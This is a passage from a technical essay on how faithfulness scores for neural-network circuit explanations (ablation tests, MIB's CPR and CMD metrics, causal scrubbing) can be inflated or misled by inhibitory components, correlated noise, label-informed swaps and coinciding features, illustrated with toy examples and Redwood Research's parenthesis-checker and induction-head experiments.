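The test can also miss heads whose contributions cancel. When contributions add up, the gap between circuit and model is the sum of the heads outside the circuit, whatever K is. For the circuit with only the +3 head, that sum is +1 − 1 = 0. Both totals are 3 with nothing removed and 0 with the +3 head removed, so the circuit passes the test for every K even though it omits two heads. The test finds omitted heads when they change their output in response to the removal of others, as backup heads do, or when their contributions don't cancel. To find a cancelling pair, a researcher has to ablate heads outside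 the circuit as well. For example, removing the −1 head from the intact network raises its total from 3 to 4.

### How a search leaves inhibitory parts out

Wang and colleagues found the negative heads because they looked for effects in either direction, which automated searches may not do. A typical search scores each edge by how much it affects the task, ranks the edges, and keeps the top-ranked ones. If it ranks them from most helpful to most harmful, inhibitory edges come last and a small circuit will contain none of them. McDougall and colleagues warn that, for this reason, methods designed to find only positive components will not give faithful explanations.

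Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, suspected that one of their own high scores had this flaw. They compared search methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count. In one task, the model reads "diamonds, and other" and should continue with a category such as "gems". A method that estimates each edge's effect from gradients found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully matched the model's performance. Circuits chosen by patching each edge never did as well, which is odd because the gradient method only approximates the effects that patching measures. Hanna and colleagues cautioned that the circuit might have reached its score by missing important heads that work against the task, though they did not present this as a finding.

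As a precaution, they had already ranked edges by the absolute size of their scores. They note that ranking by signed score would have produced circuits that perform better but leave out components that matter because they hurt performance. Two papers from 2026 also rank by absolute size: *Induction Meets Biology*, which studies how models of protein sequences detect repeats, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

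Ranking by absolute size helps only if the search continues long enough to reach the inhibitory edges. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target score, usually at least 80 percent. *Induction Meets Biology* uses 85 percent. In the three-head network, the +3 head comes first and scores 100 percent, so the search stops before reaching the −1 head. *Representational Simplicity* reports the circuit size at several targets, which at least shows how much the size depends on the target.

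*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cautions that the raw probability of the correct answer can fail to reveal components that suppress wrong answers, and recommends the logit difference instead. It also distinguishes three properties that a single score tends to conflate: whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, whether it contains everything the model uses, and whether it produces correct answers on its own. In the three-head network, the circuit that scores 133 percent has only the third property. The circuit with only the +3 head reproduces the behaviour and answers correctly, but it is incomplete.

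### Performance or closeness to the model

For a researcher who wants to know only which components help with a task, a higher score is better, even if the circuit outperforms its network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that the literature used "faithfulness" both for this aim and for the aim of capturing every component with a measurable effect, good or bad. Some studies searched for components with one aim and scored them by the other. The benchmark therefore has a separate metric for each aim.

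Both begin with f, the score of a single circuit, which rescales the logit difference in the way that loss recovered rescales the loss. The baseline is the network with every component ablated. A search method supplies a series of circuits, where C_k contains at most a proportion k of the network's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of f from 1:

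CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk  CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(C_k) | dk  (both from k = 0 to 1)

A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and join the points with straight lines.

The three-head network shows how CPR and CMD differ. Adding the heads in the order +3, +1, −1 gives scores of 0, 1, 1.33 and 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the whole network. The order +3, −1, +1 gives 0, 1, 0.67 and 1. If each head counts as a third of the network, CPR is 0.94 for the first order and 0.72 for the second, so it is higher when the inhibitory head is added last. CMD is 0.28 for both, because it counts an overshoot the same as a shortfall.

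On real models, CPR can go far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on the benchmark, in which the highest CPR was 3.20. It came from a gradient-based method on IOI sentences in Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters. Averaged over the circuit sizes tested, those circuits preferred the right name more than three times as strongly as the full model did, which makes them a very poor account of how Gemma-2 chooses names.

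The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model, which is close to perfect. The two scores must come from different series of circuits built from the same edge scores. The average distance of f from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of its average from 1, so a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Mueller and colleagues describe two ways to build the circuits, by the edges' signed scores and by their absolute values, and presumably the first produced the high CPR and the second the low CMD. If so, how the search treats inhibitory edges is enough to determine whether the circuits closely match the full model's performance or score about three times as high.

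Some entrants in the competition tried to control this directly. One team resampled the training data and dropped edges that helped on some samples and hurt on others. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges and chose the rest by the absolute size of their effect. Arad and colleagues report that combining the two criteria made the circuits more faithful, and the team's CMD scores were among the best.

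A low CMD still doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because the circuit with only the +3 head has a CMD of zero. Mueller and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly compute completeness without knowing the true circuit, so they trained a small model to contain a known circuit for IOI. In that model, they could measure how often a method scores a randomly chosen true edge higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would do this half the time, and the best method they compared did it 81 percent of the time. The same method had a CMD of 0.03 or less on IOI in all four language models, where nobody could check the edges.

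*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) criticises both metrics for weighting all circuit sizes equally. The step from 1 to 2 percent of the components counts as much as the step from 50 to 51 percent, even though almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour by 50 percent. The paper instead averages on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the small circuits that researchers try to interpret.

### Removing the circuit instead

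*Slaying the Hydra* also measures how much the model depends on the circuit. Its "kill" score is the effect of patching the circuit while leaving everything else intact, scaled so that 1 means as much damage as patching everything. A circuit may reproduce the behaviour in full and still have a low kill score if other components can take over.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a similar check on the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges brought the score below 0.1 in every model tested, while ablating other sets of 20 edges had no comparable effect. The researchers then deleted the whole circuit, searched what was left, and found no strong backup circuit.

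That is good evidence that the 20 edges are necessary. It is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, removing only part of a circuit can easily ruin performance. A search for backups would also miss a brake, because it looks for parts that could do the task. In the three-head network, removing the +3 head takes the total from 3 to 0, so a circuit containing only that head has a perfect kill score as well as perfect faithfulness.

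Ablating the remaining heads one at a time would expose the −1 head in that example, but this can fail when two heads that lower the logit difference compensate for each other. Removing only head 10.7 from the IOI circuit raises its logit difference from 3.10 to 3.27, and removing only head 11.10 raises it to 3.13. Removing both raises it to 4.07, an increase nearly five times the sum of the separate increases. McDougall and colleagues found one reason for this, which is that when head 10.7 no longer suppresses the prediction of a repeated word, head 11.10 can suppress it instead. *Representational Simplicity* therefore ablates components jointly, to see whether one that looks weak becomes necessary once its substitutes are gone.

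## Resampling that makes the model perform better than it should

A scrubbed network can outperform the intact one even if the intact one has no inhibitory components. Swapping activations can average out the network's errors or supply information the network never had.

### Noise drawn in separate pieces

Errors average out when several parts of a network go wrong together and scrubbing separates them. For any two quantities X and Y,

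Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high at the same time. Suppose X and Y are the same random noise, with variance 1. Their covariance is also 1, so X + Y has variance 4. If scrubbing takes X from one input and Y from another, their covariance is 0 and X + Y has variance 2. Noise that averages zero adds its variance to the squared error, so the loss falls by 2.

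Redwood Research describes this problem in a toy model of features that share a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks trained on synthetic data can represent more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active, though the features then interfere with each other. Redwood's example uses a variant studied in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), with quadratic activations that make the mathematics easier.

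In its simplest form, the input consists of two independent features, x1 and x2, each with average 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is x1² + x2². The network has only one neuron, so it computes

(x1 + x2)² = x1² + x2² + 2·x1·x2

The last term, the interference, is zero whenever either feature is zero, so sharing a neuron works well for rare features. The product x1·x2 has variance 1, so the interference adds 4 to the average squared error.

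Chan and colleagues rewrite the interference as x1·x2 + x1·x2. Causal scrubbing allows this because the output stays the same on every input. If the hypothesis is that both terms are noise, and they are sampled from different inputs, the interference adds 2 to the loss instead of 4.

Now we add a component u, also with variance 1, to both the correct answer and the network's output. If we wrongly hypothesize that u is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it with an independent value. The difference between the original and replacement values has variance 2, so omitting u raises the loss by exactly as much as splitting the interference lowers it.

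| Treatment of the interference | Treatment of u | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | Intact | 4 |
| Drawn from one random input | Kept | 4 |
| Halves drawn from two inputs | Kept | 2 |
| Halves drawn from two inputs | Called irrelevant | 4 |
| Drawn from one random input | Called irrelevant | 6 |

The hypothesis in the fourth row recovers 100 percent of the loss whatever the baseline, although it omits a component that the network uses on every input. If the interference were split into four equal pieces, it would add only 1 to the loss. The total loss would then be 3, and the hypothesis would score above 100 percent.

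Comparing a hypothesis's outputs with the network's, as critics of the average loss proposed, doesn't separate the good hypothesis from the bad one here. The hypothesis in the second row keeps u and treats the interference as a single unexplained term. Its outputs differ from the network's by a mean squared distance of 8, since the original interference and its replacement contribute 4 each. The distance for the hypothesis in the fourth row is also 8, with 4 from the original interference, 2 from the two replacement halves together and 2 from the missing u. Someone who wants explanations to cover the interference could reasonably reject both hypotheses, but the measure doesn't rank the one that keeps u any higher. Chan and colleagues doubted that replacing the average loss with a KL divergence would fix problems of this kind.

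The gain isn't special to squared error either. Let f be the loss as a function of the noise, and let N′ and N″ be the noise on two different inputs. If f is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, then

f(N′ + N″) ≤ ½ f(2N′) + ½ f(2N″)

The right-hand side averages to the loss when both terms come from the same input. Log loss is convex in the logits, so if the noise adds directly to the logits and is independent of the rest of the output, drawing the two terms from separate inputs can't raise the loss on average.

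Separate draws can make performance worse when the errors offset each other, because removing their negative covariance increases the variance. The effect also depends on what later layers do with the activations. *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* describes a similar case, in which the order of trials was shuffled separately for each recorded neuron. This removes the noise that the neurons share but leaves each neuron's own range of responses unchanged. A decoder that pooled the responses performed 44 percent better on average after shuffling. For a decoder with optimised weights, shuffling had no systematic effect and sometimes made performance worse.

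### The same effect in the parenthesis checker

Redwood Research cites its own parenthesis checker as a real example. One head in the checker's last layer tests whether the nesting depth ever drops below zero. It reads an activation at every position in the string, and evidence of a failure at a single position can make the network output "unbalanced".

In experiment 3a, the hypothesis was that the head depends only on whether the test succeeds at each position. Scrubbing therefore replaced the activation at each position with one from a different string that had the same test result there. This recovered 77 percent of the loss. The main problem was that some positions pass the test but still produce activations that the head treats as failures. If 2 percent of activations were misleading in this way, a string of 40 parentheses would receive at least one of them 55 percent of the time. The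 scrubbed network did classify far too many strings as unbalanced, and its loss on balanced strings was 3.61.

The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific. The activation at each position is a sum of terms from earlier parts of the network. They claimed that only the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two blocks of neurons carry the result of the test, and that the other terms, which come from the symbol itself and the second attention layer, don't matter.

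In experiment 3d, the three relevant terms all came from one string, and the rest came from a random string. In experiment 3c, the three relevant terms also came from separate strings.

| Experiment | Strings mixed at each position | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | 0.97 | 85% | 77% |
| 3d | 2 | 0.81 | 87% | 81% |
| 3c | 4 | 0.69 | 87% | 84% |

The researchers had expected the added detail to lower the score. They concluded that mixing terms from different strings had diluted the misleading signal. When all the terms come from one string, their evidence of imbalance can add up. A term from another string usually lacks that evidence, so the total is less likely to trigger the head.

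Each experiment used 2,000 scrubbed inputs. If we treat the runs as independent, the fall in loss from 3a to 3c is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 3a to 3d is only about twice its standard error.

The researchers considered neither gain legitimate. If the hypothesis is true, the terms at a position can equally well come from different strings or from the same one. Experiment 3a drew them all from one string and scored 77 percent. The more specific hypotheses explained none of the misleading signal.

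Experiment 3b, the version used in the full hypothesis, also reached 84 percent, but by correcting a mistake in the original test. That test assumed that a head in the first layer attends only to the current parenthesis and those after it, when it also attends somewhat to earlier ones. After the researchers allowed for this, scrubbing no longer swapped in many of the misleading activations. The scrubbed losses in 3b and 3c were almost identical, at 0.68 and 0.69, even though only 3b reflected a better understanding of the network.

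Chan and colleagues mention the surprising result as a case in which they were unsure which of two reasonable hypotheses to prefer, so lost correlation can cause problems in practice. Nobody was trying to inflate the score, and the researchers noticed the problem partly because the score moved in the wrong direction. If the more specific claims had also contained an error that lowered the score by a few points, it might have stayed near 77 percent and raised no suspicion.

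### Drawing activations together or separately

When several activations are irrelevant under a hypothesis, their replacements could come from the same example or from different ones. By default, Redwood Research uses one example for all the irrelevant inputs to a given node, and samples separately for each node. Without such a rule, the result would depend on arbitrary choices about the graph, such as whether an attention layer appears as one node or as one node per head. Redwood Research also wants the network's inputs to stay somewhat realistic, with some of their usual correlations intact, but says it doesn't know exactly which correlations matter.

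The default gives only partial protection. In the toy model, it would keep the two halves of the interference together if both fed directly into the final sum. But a researcher could also write the neuron's output as

x1·(x1 + x2) + x2·(x1 + x2)

and assign one part to each feature. This looks like a natural way to separate the features, but each part now contains half of the interference. If the hypothesis says that one part matters only through x1² and the other only through x2², the two halves feed different nodes and scrubbing draws them separately.

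Something similar could happen in larger networks. To explain a neuron that serves several features, Redwood Research recommends making a copy of the relevant neurons for each feature. Each additional copy could separate errors that occur together in the real network. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) describes some neurons as encoding many more features than others, so the risk may be greatest in a small number of neurons.

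When the researchers repeated experiment 3d on the parenthesis checker but drew the second attention layer's output at all positions from one string, the loss went up. The same change made very little difference in their other experiments. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that intervention results depend on choices that researchers often leave implicit, such as the replacement value and the metric. Whether replacements come from the same input is another choice worth reporting.

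### The hash-guessing game

A hypothesis can also improve the score by using the correct answers to select the swaps. Redwood Research illustrates this with a guessing game. Each input is a number and a mode, which is EASY or HARD with equal probability. The task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that is practically impossible to predict without computing it. The network can answer "0", "1" or "I don't know", and the rewards are as follows.

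| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The network can't compute hashes, so each guess has an even chance of being right. A guess earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 points on average in EASY mode and ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 points in HARD mode. The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode, which is what the network does. Its average reward is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

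The false hypothesis treats the network as a single block that outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct bit in HARD mode. Scrubbing therefore replaces the whole input with a random one that would give the same output if the hypothesis were true, and uses the network's output on the replacement.

Suppose the original input is in HARD mode and its correct bit is 1. The permitted replacements are HARD inputs whose correct bit is 1 and EASY inputs on which the network's guess is 1. If bits and guesses are evenly split between 0 and 1, half of the replacements come from each group. The network outputs "I don't know" on a HARD replacement and "1" on an EASY one. The "1" is correct for the original input, so it earns 10 points.

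The same reasoning gives four equally likely cases.

| Original input | Replacement | Network's answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | HARD, same correct bit | "I don't know" | 0 |
| HARD | EASY, guess matches the correct bit | Correct bit | 10 |
| EASY | EASY, same guess | Same guess | 0.5 |
| EASY | HARD, correct bit matches the guess | "I don't know" | 0 |

Redwood Research concludes only that the scrubbed network does much better than the original. Averaging the rewards over the four cases gives the scrubbed network 10.5 / 4 = 2.625 points, more than ten times what the original earns.

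To convert this into a percentage, take the network's outputs shuffled across all inputs as the baseline. Half of the shuffled answers are guesses and half are "I don't know". The average reward is then 0.25 in EASY mode and −2.5 in HARD mode, or −1.125 overall. With rewards in place of losses,

recovery = (2.625 + 1.125) / (0.25 + 1.125) = 273 percent

If the baseline is instead always answering "I don't know", which earns 0 points, the same hypothesis scores 2.625 / 0.25, or 1,050 percent.

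The scrubbed network is right on half of the HARD inputs and never wrong on the others, yet no part of it can compute a hash. The experimenter supplies the information, because they need the correct bit to decide which replacements the hypothesis permits. The surplus of 2.375 points could also hide the omission of another component worth that much.

Comparing outputs does expose this false hypothesis, because scrubbing changes the network's answer in half the runs. Scrubbing under the true hypothesis, that the network guesses in EASY mode and outputs "I don't know" in HARD mode, would leave every answer unchanged.

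### Correct answers in the choice of swaps

Causal scrubbing lets a hypothesis use the correct answer, because Redwood Research includes the label in the input and treats the network and its loss function as one computation. This is harmless if the network is almost always right. The parenthesis checker is right on 99.99 percent of random strings, so matching strings by their correct labels permits almost the same swaps as matching them by the network's answers. The two ways of matching differ on inputs where the network makes mistakes or gives no answer.

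Methods that score the importance of each input feature have a similar problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation built with the true label can predict that label better than the full set of features can. The explanation does this by giving low scores to features that count against the true label. For example, a patient might have one symptom that suggests a disease and another that suggests good health. If the patient turns out to be ill, the explanation can leave out the second symptom, which makes the evidence for the disease look stronger than it was. The paper therefore argues that such methods should not have access to the true label, and suggests using the model's predicted label instead.

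Chan and colleagues describe most of their counterexamples as rather pathological, since no researcher working in good faith would propose them and a reviewer would easily notice the problem. That seems right for the hash game, where the hypothesis assumes the network has an ability it plainly lacks. But the same kind of swap can also help a much more ordinary hypothesis.

Suppose a component identifies the subject of a sentence correctly 95 percent of the time in short sentences and 65 percent of the time in long ones. The two kinds are equally common, and a mistake costs 1 in a short sentence and 5 in a long one. The average loss is

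½ × 0.05 × 1 + ½ × 0.35 × 5 = 0.9

A researcher proposes that the component represents the true subject. This is nearly correct, and it permits swaps between short and long sentences with the same subject. If subjects are equally common in both, the component is wrong 20 percent of the time everywhere after scrubbing, and the loss is

½ × 0.20 × 1 + ½ × 0.20 × 5 = 0.6

The swaps replace some of the activations on long sentences with more reliable ones from short sentences. The loss falls by a third, so the hypothesis scores above 100 percent even though it leaves out the component's main weakness.

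### Why ignoring structure can help

According to Redwood Research, causal scrubbing makes the overall combination of inputs as random as possible, subject to one constraint. At each node, the inputs that are important under the hypothesis must keep the joint distribution they would have if the interpretation ran on ordinary data.

Redwood Research had hoped this would let researchers check hypotheses much as a computer checks a mathematical proof. The checker would treat everything the hypothesis leaves out as unrelated. If ignoring a real relationship could only make the network perform worse, a hypothesis could match the network's performance only by including every relationship the performance depends on.

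Scrubbing can improve a model's performance as well as harm it. Training favours structure that lowers the loss, but it doesn't make every relationship inside a network useful on every dataset. Inhibitory components and interference, for example, can both raise the loss. If scrubbing disrupts a harmful relationship, the score rises, so a hypothesis that omits something useful can still score well.

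Redwood Research attributes the hash game to ignored correlations as well, but that is only part of the explanation. Scrubbing breaks the link between HARD mode and the answer "I don't know", but it also creates a link between the network's answers and the correct bits. A hypothesis can therefore score better because of structure it wrongly adds, as well as structure it leaves out.

Redwood Research does not consider this flaw specific to causal scrubbing. Unlike a valid proof, an explanation of a network can be overturned by new evidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies a similar kind of reasoning in mathematics, where people often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone shows otherwise. The paper leaves open whether any formal method can capture the sound uses of this assumption without also accepting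 spurious arguments. As a remedy for neural networks, Redwood proposes letting an adversary restore relationships that the hypothesis ignores and checking whether the score changes.

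## Vague hypotheses and features that coincide in the data

Scrubbing can expose a mistake only through swaps that the hypothesis permits. Redwood Research calls a hypothesis an "intervention blacklist" because scrubbing makes every swap except those the hypothesis rules out. If a component is supposed to respond to a feature, swaps that change that feature are ruled out, so scrubbing doesn't test whether the component really responds to it.

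The toy network answers "true" when z1 or z2 is above 3, and its component A holds only the answer to "is z1 above 3?". Suppose a hypothesis is right about the rest of the network but may be wrong about A. With random digits from 0 to 9, we can calculate the average share of all inputs that could supply a replacement for A's activation.

| What A supposedly holds | Inputs that can supply a replacement | Loss recovered |
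|---|---|---|
| All three numbers | 0.1% | 100% |
| The exact value of z1 | 10% | 100% |
| Whether z1 is above 3 | 52% | 100% |
| Nothing relevant | 100% | 29% |

Only the third row is correct, but the first two also score 100 percent. They attribute information to A that it doesn't have, which only rules out harmless swaps. Treating every component the way the first row treats A gives the hypothesis that everything matters, which scores 100 percent on any network.

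To rule out the second row, a researcher has to make a swap that is not allowed under the hypothesis. Replacing A's activation for z1 = 5 with its activation for z1 = 8 changes nothing, so A can't be passing on the exact value.

A hypothesis can also go untested because the dataset contains no different activation to swap in. If the hypothesis says that a component responds to a property that only one input has, the only permitted replacement for the component's activation on that input is the same activation. This is a limitation with long texts, since two long texts rarely share a detailed property.

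A hypothesis that treats a network as a single block can make a bad network look like a good one. If the hypothesis is that the network's output represents the correct label, scrubbing swaps outputs only between inputs with the same label. Each label keeps the same mixture of right and wrong answers, so the average loss can't change. For example, the program whose sums are always 2 too high recovers 100 percent of its loss under the hypothesis that it adds correctly. Comparing its outputs before and after scrubbing doesn't reveal the error either, because the program gives the same wrong answer to every list with the same correct sum.

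### Same answers, different steps

Two procedures are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input considered, even if they compute it differently. Quicksort and mergesort are an example. Quicksort picks one number, separates the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this within each group. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves.

A single node for "sorts the list" fits either, because it permits swaps only between lists with the same numbers, such as (7, 2, 9, 4) and (9, 4, 7, 2).

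Now suppose the hypothesis divides quicksort into steps and says that one component holds the numbers smaller than the first number in the list. Those numbers are 2 and 4 for both (7, 2, 9, 4) and (7, 4, 2, 8), so the hypothesis permits swapping the component's value between the two lists. But if the network is running mergesort, the component might hold the sorted first half of the list, which is (2, 7) for the first list and (4, 7) for the second. After the swap, the network merges (4, 7) with (4, 9) and outputs (4, 4, 7, 9) instead of (2, 4, 7, 9).

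In the same way, scrubbing could distinguish between orders of addition only because each of the 24 hypotheses had a node for every partial sum. If the hypotheses had instead used a single node for "adds the four digits", every order would have had a loss of zero.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a smaller example that is easier to overlook. A program takes two digits from 1 to 9, x0 and x1, and answers "true" if

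1/x0 < 1/x1

The hypothesis is that the network checks whether x0 > x1. Scheurer and colleagues ran 10,000 resamplings and got a loss of 0, the same as for the correct explanation. Random labels gave a loss of 0.49.

Scheurer and colleagues call the hypothesis technically correct, because a single node stands for any procedure with the same output. But a reader who sees "x0 > x1" will tend to imagine a direct comparison, which the program does not make. A commenter thought researchers could solve the problem by always writing down which parts of the network they are making claims about. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that the method was not at fault, but worried that people forget the distinction when a task has an obvious algorithm.

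Another commenter noticed that the two conditions are equivalent only if both numbers have the same sign. For 2 and −3, x0 > x1 is true but 1/x0 < 1/x1 is false. If the program runs on whole numbers from −9 to 9, excluding zero, and its own answers still serve as the labels, the conditions disagree whenever the signs differ, which is half the time. Scrubbing under the hypothesis x0 > x1 then gives a wrong answer on 49.8 percent of runs, the same as shuffling the labels. The loss recovered falls from 100 percent to zero, although the program and the hypothesis are unchanged.

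Whether two procedures are equivalent depends on the dataset. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an explanation is only as reassuring as "the most malicious implementation compatible with it", because procedures that agree on the test data may behave very differently on other data.

They advise making hypotheses more specific, so that fewer procedures fit. This doesn't remove the problem, because each smaller node still fits any procedure that produces the right output. They would also like evaluations to include a measure of specificity. Redwood Research also prefers the more specific of two explanations if all else is equal, but considers defining specificity outside the method's scope.

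Causal scrubbing also accepts explanations that nobody would find useful. A researcher can replace the interpretation with a lookup table that lists the right output for every input. If the network is perfect, its loss is zero on every input, so a researcher can also replace the network and its loss function together with the constant 0. Redwood Research accepts both replacements as valid, because causal scrubbing is meant to check whether an explanation is faithful, and people have to judge for themselves whether it is useful.

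### The wrong feature in the parenthesis checker

A hypothesis that is specific about a component can also name the wrong feature and still recover most of the loss, if that feature usually coincides with the right one in the data. This happened in Redwood's experiments on the parenthesis checker.

In experiment 1a, the hypothesis was that two of the three heads, 1.0 and 2.0, check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the third, 2.1, checks the nesting depth. The hypothesis in experiment 1b was the same, except that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis.

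| Experiment | Loss on balanced strings | Loss on unbalanced strings | Loss on all strings | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: equal counts | 1.31 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b: equal counts and opens correctly | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |

The two features differ only on strings such as ")(()", which has two parentheses of each kind but begins with a closing one. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 treat such strings as unbalanced. But Experiment 1a allowed the heads' activations on "(())" to be replaced with those on ")(()", so the network often rejected balanced strings.

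Experiment 1b stopped those swaps but allowed new ones, in which a string like ")(()" could replace one with unequal counts. If the heads had only been counting, the new swaps would have given the network false evidence of balance and raised the loss on unbalanced strings. That loss fell slightly instead, which supports the revised feature.

The researchers acknowledged that they would not have known from the result of 1a alone that anything needed fixing. They already suspected the second condition because they had plotted the output of head 2.0 and seen that it was negative for many strings with equal counts.

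A score of 88 percent looks respectable partly because of the baseline. If the constant guess, with its loss of 0.573, scores zero, experiment 1a recovers only 9 percent and experiment 1b recovers 48 percent. On this scale, 1b is clearly better and the hypothesis in 1a looks weak. To find which part of a hypothesis is at fault, the researchers suggest running an experiment twice, scrubbing one particular component only the first time, and measuring how much of the added loss disappears the second time.

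How well a wrong feature scores depends on how closely it tracks the right one. In a simple case, we can calculate this exactly. Suppose a network outputs a yes-or-no feature F, the labels are also F, and the loss is the share of wrong answers. If F is true for a proportion p of the inputs, two random inputs disagree about F with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the shuffled baseline. A hypothesis that names another yes-or-no feature, H, permits swaps only between inputs with the same value of H. The scrubbed loss is therefore the average of the same expression within the two groups that H defines, and the formula for loss recovered reduces to

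loss recovered = r²

where r is the correlation between F and H. If each feature is true half the time and they disagree on 2 percent of inputs, r is 0.96 and the wrong feature scores 92 percent. If they disagree on 10 percent, it scores 64. If they never disagree in the dataset, it scores 100, and no amount of resampling from that dataset will reveal the mistake.

A later experiment on the checker shows that a hypothesis can score high even when one of its claims adds little to the score. The researchers added the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the result of their test from head 0.0, which reads the string in the first layer. This more detailed hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the loss. They then replaced head 0.0's output on those paths with its output on a random string, as if it were irrelevant, and still recovered 84 percent. They considered the difference significant, so head 0.0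 probably does matter. But the 88 percent alone is not strong evidence for the head's role, because most of that score remains when its output is replaced.

### Specificity against score in the induction study

Adding detail to a hypothesis usually lowers its score. Redwood Research also tested causal scrubbing on induction heads, which help a language model repeat sequences it has already seen. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers.

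Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". "Dursley" enters the model as three pieces, " D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should now predict "ley". In the standard account of this behavior, called induction, an attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions where they match.

1. At the first "ley", a head in the first layer copies information about the previous piece, "urs".
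2. At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query from that piece.
3. The query matches the key at the first "ley", because the key contains the copied "urs".
4. The induction head copies "ley" to the output as its prediction.

Under this account, the head's query and value each come only from the token at their own position, and its key comes only from the previous-token head.

The researchers used examples that ended in pieces of text for which induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when they gave its two induction heads an unrelated text. They used the higher loss as the baseline, so each percentage is the share of the 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovers. This baseline keeps the other parts of the model, which contribute most to its predictions, from inflating the score.

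They first tested the three claims separately, each time replacing everything the claim called irrelevant with activations from another text and leaving the other two inputs alone. The value claim recovered 90 percent of the loss, the key claim 79 percent, and the query claim 51 percent. Tested together, the three claims recovered 35 percent. They had asked some people who had written about induction heads to predict this last number, and the guesses were roughly right, so these specialists already knew that the standard account left out a good deal.

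They then loosened the hypothesis in stages.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, but how their attention varies between texts doesn't matter | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| As above, but queries and keys can use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| As above, but four first-layer heads keep all their usual inputs | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
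| As in the third row, but for the query, three heads act as if they attend only to the current piece | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The second version allows for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current position. This changes the representation of each piece in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have adapted to it. The third version allows for longer matches. In the example, both " D" and "urs" occurred before, and a match of two pieces is better evidence of repetition than a match of one.

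For the fourth version, the researchers looked at heads that attend to every copy of the current word. At one occurrence of "Democratic", for example, such a head attends to all the others. Because these heads read the text directly, every copy gives them the same information, and the result is nearly the same as if they had attended only to the current word. But scrubbing had replaced their attention patterns with ones from another text, where the copies were in different places. When the researchers stopped scrubbing these heads and the previous-token head, the score rose to 91 percent.

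They were satisfied with the score but not with the explanation, because it no longer described what the four heads were doing. For the last version, they split the output of three of the heads into two parts: the output each head would have if it attended only to the current piece, and the remainder. They kept the first part and took the remainder from another text. This let them make a definite claim about the heads and still recover 86 percent.

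The fourth version scores higher than the fifth (91 against 86), but the fifth is more detailed about how the model works. Its new claim about the query lowers the score by only one point (98 against 97). Most of the drop comes from the key, for which the researchers went back to the third version. The method doesn't determine how large a drop in score to accept for a more detailed claim, so the choice between the two versions is a matter of judgement.

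In every row of the table, the score for all three claims together is within two points of the product of their separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36 percent. We'd expect this if each false claim removes a fixed share of the heads' effect, whatever happens to their other inputs. Three claims that each recover 90 percent would then recover about 73 percent together. A study that tested only the claim about the value could have reported 90 percent for an account that recovers only about a third when all three claims are tested together.

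### What paired prompts have in common

The choice of replacement inputs can also make a test of a hypothesis weaker than it looks. In activation patching, researchers often use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, which helps isolate the components that respond to the difference. But if a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, even if the network depends on it heavily.

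Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, x and y, and each pair of inputs differs only in y, as in (3, 2) and (3, −2). A researcher proposes a circuit that includes the component for y but omits the one for x. On the first input, patching replaces x with the partner's value, which is also 3, so the answer is still 6. The circuit scores 100 percent on every such pair. If the replacement came from a different pair, with x = 5, the answer would be 10 and the omission would be obvious.

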